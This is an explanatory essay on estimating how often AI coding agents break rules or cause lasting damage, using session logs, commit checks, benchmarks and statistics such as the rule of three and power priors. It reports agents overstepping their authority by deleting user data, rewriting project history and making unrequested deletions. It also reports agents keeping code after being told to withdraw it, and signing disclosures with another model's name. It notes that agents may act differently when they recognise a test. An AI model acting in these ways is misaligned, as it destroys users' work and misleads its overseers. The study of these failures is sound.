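The 11 severe episodes include all kinds of failure, so they are not a count of broken rules. In most, the agent went beyond what the developer had authorised, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. In one case, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's Terraform changes destroyed user data by recreating the store of user accounts. Its later changes threatened to do so again. Tang and colleagues' model labelled this a violation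 of an explicit constraint, but described the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the loss became visible. The first deletion, like the one at DataTalks.Club, looks more like a mistake than disobedience.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes. The rising share may mean only that other problems shrank faster, and the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses did fall in these logs. Suppose, with invented figures, that episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages while violations rose from 30% to 45% of episodes. Violations would then have fallen slightly, from 30 to 27 per 1,000 messages.

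Part of the overall decline may also reflect a change in how people use agents. Terminal sessions have fewer episodes per message than editor sessions (0.051 against 0.132), and they cluster late in the period. Violations make up 49% of episodes in the terminal and 32% in the editor. When Tang and colleagues re-estimated the trends in shares separately for each setting, the share of violations rose in both.

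The Reddit reports suggest the opposite. Mittal and colleagues grouped ignored instructions with departures from an agreed plan, and found that this group's share of reported failures fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. Over the same months, the share of complaints about agents that waste resources or run on without progress grew. Both trends can be real, because a share also depends on how many other failures are reported. Neither trend shows whether an agent had become more likely to break a given rule.

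### From 11 episodes to an interval

For a team that fears permanent loss, the bottom row of the table matters most:

11 ÷ 20,574 = 0.00053, or about 5.3 per 10,000 sessions

That is roughly one in 1,870. Another 20,574 sessions of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 11 severe episodes again, so the rate needs an interval around it. The usual model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of observing exactly k events is

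P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. Its lower end, about 5.5, is the λ at which 11 or more episodes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, about 19.7, is the λ at which 11 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 20,574 sessions gives roughly 2.7 to 9.6 episodes per 10,000 sessions, or between one in 3,700 and one in 1,050.

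The relative width of such an interval depends on the number of events, not the number of sessions. One event is compatible with an expected count from 0.03 to 5.6, and 100 events with an expected count from 81 to 122. Eleven events are enough to show that the rate is a few per 10,000, but not whether it is three or nine.

The analysis so far accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 11 episodes are independent, the labels are right, and the sessions are the ones we care about. There is reason to doubt each assumption.

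Failures cluster within repositories. A session had a 52% chance of at least one episode if the previous session in the same repository had one, and a 34% chance if it didn't. Those figures cover failures of every kind, because 11 severe episodes are too few to test for clustering. But a dangerous setup may well cause more than one severe episode in the same project, as nearly happened to the developer with the login problem. If severe episodes tended to come in pairs, the 11 would count as only five or six independent events, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.9 to 12 per 10,000.

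The severity labels are a bigger worry. When two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand, the model's severity label matched their agreed answer 64% of the time, the lowest of the six labels tested. That check has little bearing on the 11 severe episodes, because if 0.07% of episodes are severe, a sample of 100 probably contained none. Severe cases that the model labelled as milder matter more. If 1% of the 1,361 episodes labelled easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, the count would rise from 11 to about 25, which is outside the Poisson interval. Tang and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. Two per cent of 16,118 would be about 320, so that check is far too coarse to confirm a count of 11.

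Tang and colleagues counted only failures that developers visibly objected to in the chat. This keeps the model from reporting complaints that nobody made, but it misses failures that developers fixed silently or never noticed. A developer who has just lost a database may also call the hosting company instead of typing a complaint, and may not want to publish the log afterwards. These gaps would make the true rate higher than the measured one. On the other hand, developers who publish their agent logs are likely to be early adopters, and they may give agents more freedom than a cautious company would.

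The denominator is also too large, because it includes sessions in which the agent had no access to anything irreplaceable. If only one session in ten offered such access, the rate would be about 53 per 10,000 relevant sessions. The sessions also come from several agents. The logs do not identify the agent in 44% of sessions, and the SpecStory files do not record the model. A company deciding about a particular agent in 2026 would be relying on a rate from a mixture of products, some nearly two years old.

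Finally, these were mostly sessions with a person at the keyboard. Among the episodes visibly resolved in the logs, 91% needed the developer to push back first. Tang and colleagues warn that developers are catching mistakes before they spread, and that this protection will weaken as agents work longer in the background. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to interrupt it, so its rate of lasting damage could be much higher than 5.3 per 10,000. The figure is still a better starting point for a cost calculation than news stories, as long as whoever does the calculation also tries values several times larger.

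### Rules checked against the agents' own commits

Voria and colleagues took instructions from context files and checked whether the code agents later wrote complied with them, so their method did not depend on complaints. They studied 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes to a project) from 268 public repositories. Agents had made each commit while a known version of the file was in force.

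The researchers excluded most of the instructions before testing. A language model extracted 14,902 candidates, but only 6,552 were explicit, called for a concrete action and would leave a trace in the files. For example, an instruction to run a linter, a program that checks code for common faults, is clear, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten small checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of these tests and at least one other script largely agreed with it. That gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions, but only 2,053 of these had a commit that changed the right type of file. The researchers ran 18,594 checks for those 2,053.

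Average compliance across the 2,053 instructions was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some, so the average is a poor estimate of how likely an agent is to obey any given rule. A team that spot-checks a few rules and finds them obeyed has therefore learned little about the others.

Small samples explain some of this split, but not all of it. The median instruction had only three commits to check, and 540 instructions had just one, so their compliance could only be 0% or 100%. But if agents followed each instruction at random 60% of the time, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would be always or never followed (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, the actual figure was 86%.

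Faulty scripts could produce the same pattern, though. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) faithfully checked their instructions. The most common error was treating an example in the context file as the rule itself, for instance by requiring a particular file name that was only an illustration. A script with that fault will probably fail commit after commit, making it look as if agents never follow the instruction. If 29% of all 2,053 scripts are unfaithful, about 590 are faulty, compared with 766 instructions in the "never" group. Some of the "never" results are probably measurement errors, but the inspection was too small to estimate how many.

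Other errors make agents look better than they are. Of the accepted scripts, 62% report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered commits by file type to avoid this, but a commit can touch the right type of file without being relevant to the rule. The scripts can also make agents look worse, because they check whole files and may count faults that were there before the agent started. Voria and colleagues could not determine the net effect of these biases, so the 59.8% average could be too high or too low. The sharp split between rules is a safer finding, though the size of the "never" group remains uncertain.

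Voria and colleagues' study also lacks the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. An agent that names its functions in the style the context file requires might have done so without the file. Voria and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their preference for specific, project-level instructions reduces the problem. They also compare agents, and found that commits by GitHub Copilot complied with 66.0% of instructions on average, and those by Claude Code with 52.2%. The gap persisted when they dropped instructions with few commits, but the two agents were working in different projects under different rules, so it may not reflect a difference between the agents themselves.

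The study also provides the least evidence about the rules that are most important for preventing serious loss. Of 99 security instructions that seemed checkable, only 18 had both an accepted script and a relevant commit. A rule such as "do not delete production data" would probably not have been among those 18, because an agent can delete a live database without changing the project's code.

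## Reading a controlled test of reliability

A controlled test has a known exposure and repeated trials. It can also compare the same task with and without the instruction, which logs and commits do not provide.

That comparison can change what a good score means. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether coding agents run the checks that an open-source project requires before anyone submits code. OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.5 model ran the checks in 23 of 25 runs (92%) when the researchers quoted the requirement in a context file that the harness loaded. It also ran them in 23 of 25 runs when the rule was only in the project's own documents, which agents hardly ever opened. Quoting the rule made no measurable difference, apparently because GPT-5.5 checks its work by default. Without the second set of runs, a reader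 could have wrongly credited the rule for the 92% compliance.

### A checklist

Suppose a company tests the rule "do not delete production data" and publishes a violation rate. Before relying on the figure, a reader needs to know about:

- The tasks. Deletion must be a plausible way to finish them, or the runs do not count as exposure. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) deals with this by scoring each project rule only in the runs that bring it into play.
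- The access. If the agent's credential could not delete anything, the test measured the credential and not the agent.
- The length of the runs. A five-minute task is weak evidence about an overnight session, in which the rule competes with far more text.
- The wording of the rule, where the agent read it, and whether some runs left it out.
- The scoring. Checking whether the tables still exist is more reliable than asking a language model to judge a transcript. Testing only whether the code works will miss broken rules altogether. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent's change to the software library Jinja that passed 171 functional checks but lacked a changelog entry the project requires.
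- The number of runs, and the number of different tasks they cover. In a submission to the US standards agency, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers argue that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable performance. They also ask testers to publish the variation between runs, the worst outcomes and the transcripts.
- The versions of the model and the harness. A result for last year's model may not hold for its successor.

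### Breaches of stated rules

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, consists of 106 reported faults from 49 open-source projects whose maintainers have written rules about AI contributions. Some projects ban AI-written code. Others require contributors to disclose their use of AI, run certain checks, or leave a step to a human, such as opening the pull request (the formal proposal to add the code). For each fault, the researchers asked the agent only to fix it, and scored whether the agent followed one of the project's rules.

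The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another harness, OpenCode, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one condition, they left the rule wherever the project kept it. In another, they quoted it in a context file that the harness loads automatically. In a third, they let the agent finish without help and, if it had broken the rule, sent one message naming the clause and asking for a correction. The table gives the range across the four agents.

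| Rule | Compliance, rule left in place | Compliance, rule quoted | Breaches corrected after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute AI-written code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | 0–33% |

Most failures in the first condition came from agents that hadn't read the rule, so they were not disobedience. Excluding projects whose rule was already in a file that loads automatically, agents opened the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 breaches came from agents that never opened it. The low scores are still bad news for maintainers, because agents seldom look for such rules.

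The second condition comes closer to testing obedience. Quoting the disclosure rule raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 37% to 77%, so a written rule can have a large effect. Quoting a ban on AI contributions had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 declined the work in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents never did. Even after the message that named the ban and asked for withdrawal, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew most often, in 7 of 30. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add to their work but resist instructions to undo it.

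This is good evidence that an agent can break a rule in a loaded file to complete its task, but it is less direct evidence about a rule like "do not delete production data". The user had asked for a fix that the project did not allow, so the agent had to choose between two authorities. A user who forbids deletion while asking for a repair creates no such conflict, unless the repair requires deletion. The agent was also working in a sandbox, where the researchers treated a finished contribution as if the agent had submitted it. Code on the user's own machine arguably does not yet break a ban on contributing.

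The scoring is careful. A run counts as a refusal only if the agent says it is declining because of the project's policy. GPT-5.3-Codex produced no contribution in 19 runs. A cruder check might have counted these as refusals, but the transcripts showed that the agent had failed to solve the problem or given up. The researchers also checked whether disclosures were true. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, which would pass a check that only looked for a disclosure.

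In their summary, Yang and colleagues credit reminders and quotations, as well as feedback, with raising the rate at which agents run checks to between 90% and 100%, but in their results only feedback did that. The samples are also small, with about 25 to 30 runs per agent in most conditions and 9 or 10 for the rule about leaving a step to a human. Voria and colleagues point out that the benchmark covers rules about AI contributions and not the wider guidance in context files.

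### Unrequested extra actions

An agent can follow every instruction and still do things that nobody asked for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with about 7,400 small jobs built from 115 code repositories. A job might be to write one function, delete a file, move a function to another file, or run a function and report the result. The researchers compared the repository before and after each run, and used a language model to judge conduct that appears only in the log. They tested models that were no longer new in 2026: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each in three open-source harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

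The agents often made unrequested changes, many of them trivial. When asked to fill in a function, OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the function's existing description in 59% of runs, while Claude Code did so in 2%. When asked to run or test a function, Claude Code created unrequested files in 79% of runs.

Unrequested deletions are more serious. In the file-management jobs, agents removed a file they should have kept in 3.5% to 24% of runs, depending on the harness and model. In some of these runs, the user did want a file deleted. One job asks the agent to find and remove the file that does not belong in a folder, and agents often skipped the analysis and removed the wrong one. Grigorev lost his course site in a similar way. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, so each probably comes from about 200 runs, far fewer than the size of the benchmark suggests.

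Do and colleagues' most striking figure is a failure to read files properly in up to 98.5% of cases, which they class as a boundary violation. An agent fails this measure if it misses any file on a predefined list or unnecessarily opens a file that isn't on the list. Acting without reading enough can lead to damage, as it may have at PocketOS, but isn't itself damage. The separate figures for deletions, edits and changes to the computer's setup are a better guide to how often agents exceed their task.

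Those figures depend heavily on the harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages, in 53% of the run-and-test jobs under OpenHands, 11% under smolagents and 5% under Agno. A language model made these judgments, but it agreed with human annotators in 92.5% of a sample of 200. Agreement was lower, at 72%, on whether the agent had completed the task.

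Do and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without written rules about staying within the task. With the rules, the average rate across 11 kinds of misbehaviour went from 12.8% to 13.0% under smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% under OpenHands. Replacing the rules with narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, lowered the averages to 10.5% and 15.8%. A system that chose suitable rules and tools for each job lowered them to 6.1% and 12.3%.

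The researchers infer that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion because the rules they tried included general advice, such as inspecting the relevant files first. Disclosure improved greatly when Yang and colleagues quoted one specific clause to a newer model. General advice to be careful may do little even where a precise instruction would work.

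### Twelve measures of reliability

Both benchmarks count particular kinds of bad conduct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines more broadly whether an agent behaves dependably when a task is repeated or its conditions change. The paper appeared as a preprint in February, and the final version was published at the machine-learning conference ICML. It divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and assesses them with twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

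| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and similar quantities stay stable |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
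| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
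| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks with a violation |

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, which Rabanser and colleagues tested on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contain errors. They ran every task five times under identical conditions. In separate runs they reworded the instructions, changed the data formats, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing.

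The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They are clearly more accurate than earlier models but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors.

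The separate scores are more informative than the average. Twelve of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 when tools fail, but only two reach that level when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning. This is a reason to distrust any test that uses only one wording of a rule, although the metric measures task success, not obedience. The agents are also poor at telling their successes from their failures. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 on discrimination, the measure of this ability, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A company could not rely on that agent's stated confidence to decide which results a person should check.

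An agent can score high on consistency by consistently failing. For each task, the outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04, but five failures also give 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it fails regularly.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging it with the other measures of reliability could hide rare disasters. GPT-4o, an older model than most of those it judged, checked the record of each run against a list of constraints. On τ-bench, these include processing the correct amounts, verifying the customer's identity, and not cancelling or changing anything the customer did not request or confirm. GPT-4o had to quote evidence for each violation. The most common violations were wrong charges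 and refunds.

The judge also scored the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Scores from 1.5 to 5.5 receive a weight of 0.25, those up to 8 a weight of 0.5, and anything higher a weight of 1. A task with several violations takes the weight of the worst. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity weight of those tasks)

Compliance on the tracker runs from 0.67 to 0.99, so the worst agent broke a constraint in a third of its tasks and the best in about one in a hundred. The best agent's safety score rounds to 1.00 because its violations subtract only 0.01 × 0.12, or about 0.001. The judge's instructions place data loss and destructive operations near the top of the 10-point scale, but the weights compress that scale further, so a lost database can count only four times as much as a minor slip. A team worried about permanent loss should read the compliance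 score and the individual severe violations, and ignore the combined figure.

The safety scores do not measure how often agents disobey rules, either. The judge uses its own list of constraints, and no runs leave a constraint out for comparison. Rabanser and colleagues have not yet validated the judge's verdicts against human ones, which they list as future work. They used one harness per benchmark and have not tested Claude Code or Codex. Runs stopped after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for hours.

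The preprint's errors show what can go wrong in a test. Its formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results until readers noticed the mistake, so the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues first announced for that metric is out of date. Agents could also find the answers to GAIA questions in a nearby file or on public websites, and file paths contained the benchmark's name, from which a model could have inferred that it was being tested. The final version fixes these faults.

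### The chance of succeeding every time

A measure called pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of eight successes in eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent over eight attempts, it is 1 − 0.1⁸, or nearly 100%. Pass@k may matter to a developer who can discard seven bad drafts, but it is useless for judging a rule against deletion, because a later clean run does not restore the data.

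The 43% depends on the attempts being independent. If an agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. This agent is easier to manage because its owner can find the tasks it fails and stop assigning them to it. The split between always-followed and never-followed rules in Voria and colleagues' commits suggests that compliance with project rules may follow the same pattern.

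Even a small failure rate makes a violation likely over enough sessions. An agent that obeys a prohibition in 99.9% of relevant sessions has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 of them without a violation (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### What a clean record proves

The same arithmetic gives a limit on what a team can conclude from a test without failures. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

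(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 clean runs the bound is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, so a rate of one violation in 200 sessions is still compatible with that result. A team needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Ruling out the rate of lasting damage in Tang and colleagues' logs, 5.3 per 10,000 sessions, would take about 5,600 clean runs. Yang and colleagues give a slightly higher bound than the rule would, 11.6% for none in 30, because they use a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% at each end.

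With one violation, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the team needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. An agent with no violations in five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks would have 130 clean runs and a bound of 2.3%. But if its behaviour depends mainly on the task, repeating a task adds little evidence, and the result is closer to that of 26 runs, with a bound of about 11%. This weakens Rabanser and colleagues' suggestion that tests like theirs could have identified the weakness in Replit's agent before it deleted Lemkin's database. They did not test that agent, and a test of this size would probably miss a deletion that happens once in several thousand sessions.

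Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the unpredictability of its remaining errors stops mattering. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% takes 3,000 runs without an error, and demonstrating 99.999% takes 300,000. A test of 3,000 runs is realistic, since *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* already reports 8,000 coding runs, with automatic checks that take a fraction of a second each. A test of 300,000 would be a very large undertaking for most companies, and its result might no longer hold for a new version of the model.

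Littlewood and Strigini (1993) set out the general problem for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that an assessor has no other evidence about it. Their calculation puts the chance of another t hours without failure at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore only one half. An assessor who wanted the same odds for a billion hours, the scale of aviation's target for catastrophic errors, would first need to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once, but the total hours stay the same. The test conditions must also match actual use throughout, which is hard to arrange for an agent whose tasks, files and permissions differ between users, and which may behave differently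 if it recognises a test.

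## Checking whether tests and incidents conflict

Incidents and a test with no failures can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team's agent broke the rule "do not delete production data" three times in 4,000 logged sessions, then completed 500 test runs without breaking it. One engineer concludes from the test that the incidents were flukes, while another concludes from the incidents that the test is useless. Both assume, without checking, that the two results conflict.

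*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) recommends checking for conflict whenever an analysis combines different sources of information. To check for it here, the team needs to calculate how likely it is that a test would show no failures if the agent failed as often during testing as it does in use.

### From three violations to a range of rates

Three violations in 4,000 sessions is 7.5 per 10,000, but a fairly wide range of true rates could have produced three. Bayesian statistics describes that range with a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a distribution chosen before seeing the data, called the prior, and updates it. For counts of rare events, the gamma distribution is convenient because the update only requires addition. It has two parameters, a and b, and makes the probability of each rate λ proportional to

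λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

Its mean is a ÷ b. Roughly speaking, a counts violations and b counts sessions. The update goes as follows:

1. Choose the prior. The Jeffreys prior for a rate sets a to 0.5 and b to 0. Adams (2017), in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a short NASA guide, recommends it when there is too little information for anything more specific, because it has little influence on the result.
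2. Find how probable the data are at each rate. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of three violations in 4,000 sessions is proportional to λ³ × e^(−4,000λ).
3. Multiply this by the prior, which is λ^(−0.5). The product is λ^2.5 × e^(−4,000λ).
4. Read off the new parameters. The product is another gamma distribution, with a = 3.5 and b = 4,000. The three violations have been added to a, and the 4,000 sessions to b.
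5. Divide a by b. The mean rate is 3.5 ÷ 4,000 = 0.000875, or about 8.8 per 10,000 sessions.

Ninety-five per cent of the distribution lies between failure rates of about 2 and 20 per 10,000, so the team knows the rate only to within a factor of ten.

### How surprising is a clean test?

If violations occur independently at rate λ, the chance of none in n runs is e^(−λn). Adams uses the same formula to show that a "100-year flood" has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade. At the team's mean rate, the results are:

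- 500 runs: e^(−0.4375), or about 65%
- 5,000 runs: e^(−4.375), or about 1.3%

An agent with this record in actual use would pass a 500-run test about two times in three, so the two results are consistent and neither engineer's argument holds. Passing a 5,000-run test would be much more surprising, and would indicate that the test differs from actual use in a way that affects how often the agent deletes data.

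The 1.3% overstates the conflict somewhat, because it treats the mean rate as if the team knew it exactly. Averaging over the whole gamma distribution gives

(b ÷ (b + n))^a = (4,000 ÷ 9,000)^3.5 ≈ 5.9%

For 500 runs, the averaged figure is 66%, almost the same as before. The team would need nearly 11,000 clean runs to bring it below 1%. A result of 5.9% is a good reason to look for a difference between the test and the sessions, but it is too weak to prove one exists.

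The team should do this check before combining the data. If it first pools the 5,000 clean runs with the sessions, the mean rate falls to 3.5 ÷ 9,000. At that rate, 5,000 runs have a 14% chance of all being clean, so the test result no longer looks odd. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) describes the general problem, which is that a check tends to miss conflicts when it uses the same data to make a prediction and to test it.

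The check also requires measuring exposure in the same unit for tests and incidents. In a well-designed test, every run gives the agent an opportunity to delete something. If only one logged session in ten gave it that opportunity, the team has three violations in 400 relevant sessions, and the mean rate is about 88 per 10,000. At that rate, a test of 500 runs has a 1.3% chance of showing no violations, so the shorter test now conflicts with the incidents too.

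When tests and incidents conflict, the likely explanations are mostly mundane. The test may have used shorter tasks, a clearer statement of the rule, a narrower credential or a newer model. Or the user may have asked for one of the three logged deletions. If the team just picks the more convenient number, it won't find out which explanation is right.

### Weighting a test by its resemblance to use

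Even when tests and incidents don't conflict, a test run is rarely as informative as a real session for estimating the rate in use. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they use old clinical trials to analyze new ones. One of their tools is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, it raises the likelihood of the older data to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the older data are ignored, and at 1 they count as much as any other evidence.

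For a clean test, the likelihood e^(−λn) becomes e^(−wλn), where w is the weight, so the n test runs count as w × n sessions. At a weight of 0.1, 5,000 runs count as 500 sessions.

The field data need a correction as well, because some violations never reach the log. If only a share r of them does, the 4,000 sessions provide only as much information about the rate as 4,000 × r fully recorded ones. The mean rate is then

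(3.5 + w × violations in the test) ÷ (4,000 × r + w × n)

The table applies this to the clean test of 5,000 runs. Each entry is the mean number of violations per 10,000 sessions.

| Weight on the test | All violations logged | Half logged | A quarter logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The answers differ by a factor of nine, depending on two numbers that the team has to judge. With the 500-run test, moving the weight from 0 to 1 lowers the rate only from 8.8 to 7.8 if every violation was logged, and from 17.5 to 14.0 if half were. A team with a small test should therefore look for unlogged violations, for example by comparing the database server's record of deletions with what its engineers reported, rather than argue about how realistic the test was.

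Under-reporting also makes the conflict stronger. If half the violations went unlogged, the averaged chance of 5,000 clean runs would drop from 5.9% to 1.2%. Under-reporting probably varies with the kind of failure. Tang and colleagues expect developers to object in the chat when an agent breaks a constraint or oversteps its task, but to fix minor coding errors silently. That would make the reporting rate r higher for broken rules than for failures in general, though they give no figure.

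There is some theory on how to set the weight. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions. For a single rate it is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + 2nD)

where D measures how much one test run differs statistically from one session (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them). If there is no difference, the weight is 1. Otherwise the test can never count for more than 1 ÷ (2D) sessions, however many runs it has. Suppose the agent's true rate is 8.75 per 10,000 in use but half that in the test. The formula gives the 5,000 runs a weight of about 0.43, so they count as roughly 2,100 sessions. If the rate in the test is a tenth of the rate in use, the weight is about 0.15 and they count as roughly 730.

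These figures are only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes large samples and the team has only a handful of violations. The team also can't calculate D, because that requires knowing both true rates. In practice, a more useful guide is Reznik's warning that large, badly matched data sets can be far worse than no extra data when they are given full weight. The bottom row of the table is therefore the riskiest to rely on, although it looks the most reassuring.

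Estimating the weight from the data, along with everything else, does not solve the problem. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a common family of models, the estimated weight goes to zero as the data accumulate if there is any discrepancy between the two sources, but does not settle at 1 even if they match perfectly. A team does better to publish the whole table and say which row it believes and why.

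### What one violation says about a rule

Many teams have no count of sessions and have just seen the agent break a rule in their context file. They can start from the split that Voria and colleagues found in public repositories, where 54.4% of rules were always followed, 37.3% were never followed and 8.3% fell in between.

Before the violation, the chance that a rule is one the agent never follows is 37.3%. A never-followed rule produces a violation every time it applies, and an always-followed rule never does. Assume that rules in the middle group fail half the time. After one violation, the chance that the rule is never followed is

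0.373 ÷ (0.373 + 0.083 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90

So a single violation raises the probability from 37% to about 90%. If this is right, a team that sees a rule broken should suspect that the rule isn't working at all before dismissing the violation as bad luck. The harness may not be loading the file, for example, or the wording may be confusing.

The calculation applies only when there is no other record of whether the agent follows the rule. If the agent had even one chance to break the rule and didn't, that rules out the possibility that it never follows it. The hypothetical team has nearly 4,000 sessions without a violation, so if the agent had a real opportunity to delete data in any of them, the 90% figure doesn't apply to the team.

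The 90% figure is less certain because half of the rules had three or fewer commits to check. An agent that follows a rule 30% of the time has a 34% chance of breaking it in all three commits (0.7³), so some rules in the "never" group are probably followed some of the time. Among rules with at least five commits, the middle group grows to 13.8%. If the remaining rules split between "always" and "never" in the same proportion as before, the 90% figure falls to about 84%.

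Faulty scripts also weaken it, since many of the checks Voria and colleagues inspected did not test the intended rule. If half of the "never" group were really rules that agents always follow, the result would be about 82%. Neither correction changes the practical advice much.

It is much harder to justify applying the result to rules about destructive acts. About four-fifths of the 2,053 rules concern implementation details, testing or documentation. A rule about naming functions applies to many commits, whereas a rule against deleting a database may matter once in months, and an agent might leave the database alone without any rule. Baseline compliance varied even among ordinary rules, averaging 63.6% for implementation details but 34.0% for rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages. That gap was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers dropped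 rules with few commits.

The "always" group is also misleading for rare events. If an agent breaks a rule in one session out of 1,000, three commits would almost certainly show no violation, and the rule would count as always followed. That is close enough to the truth for a style rule, but a team guarding production data needs to know about the rare violation.

### Errors to avoid

A clean test does not prove that the failure cannot happen, and treating it as proof is the most common mistake. After a clean test, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the Jeffreys prior gives an average. For the team's 500 clean runs, taken alone, that average is 0.5 ÷ 500, or 10 per 10,000. This is slightly higher than the estimate from the three incidents, so the team has no reason to discount the incidents because of the test.

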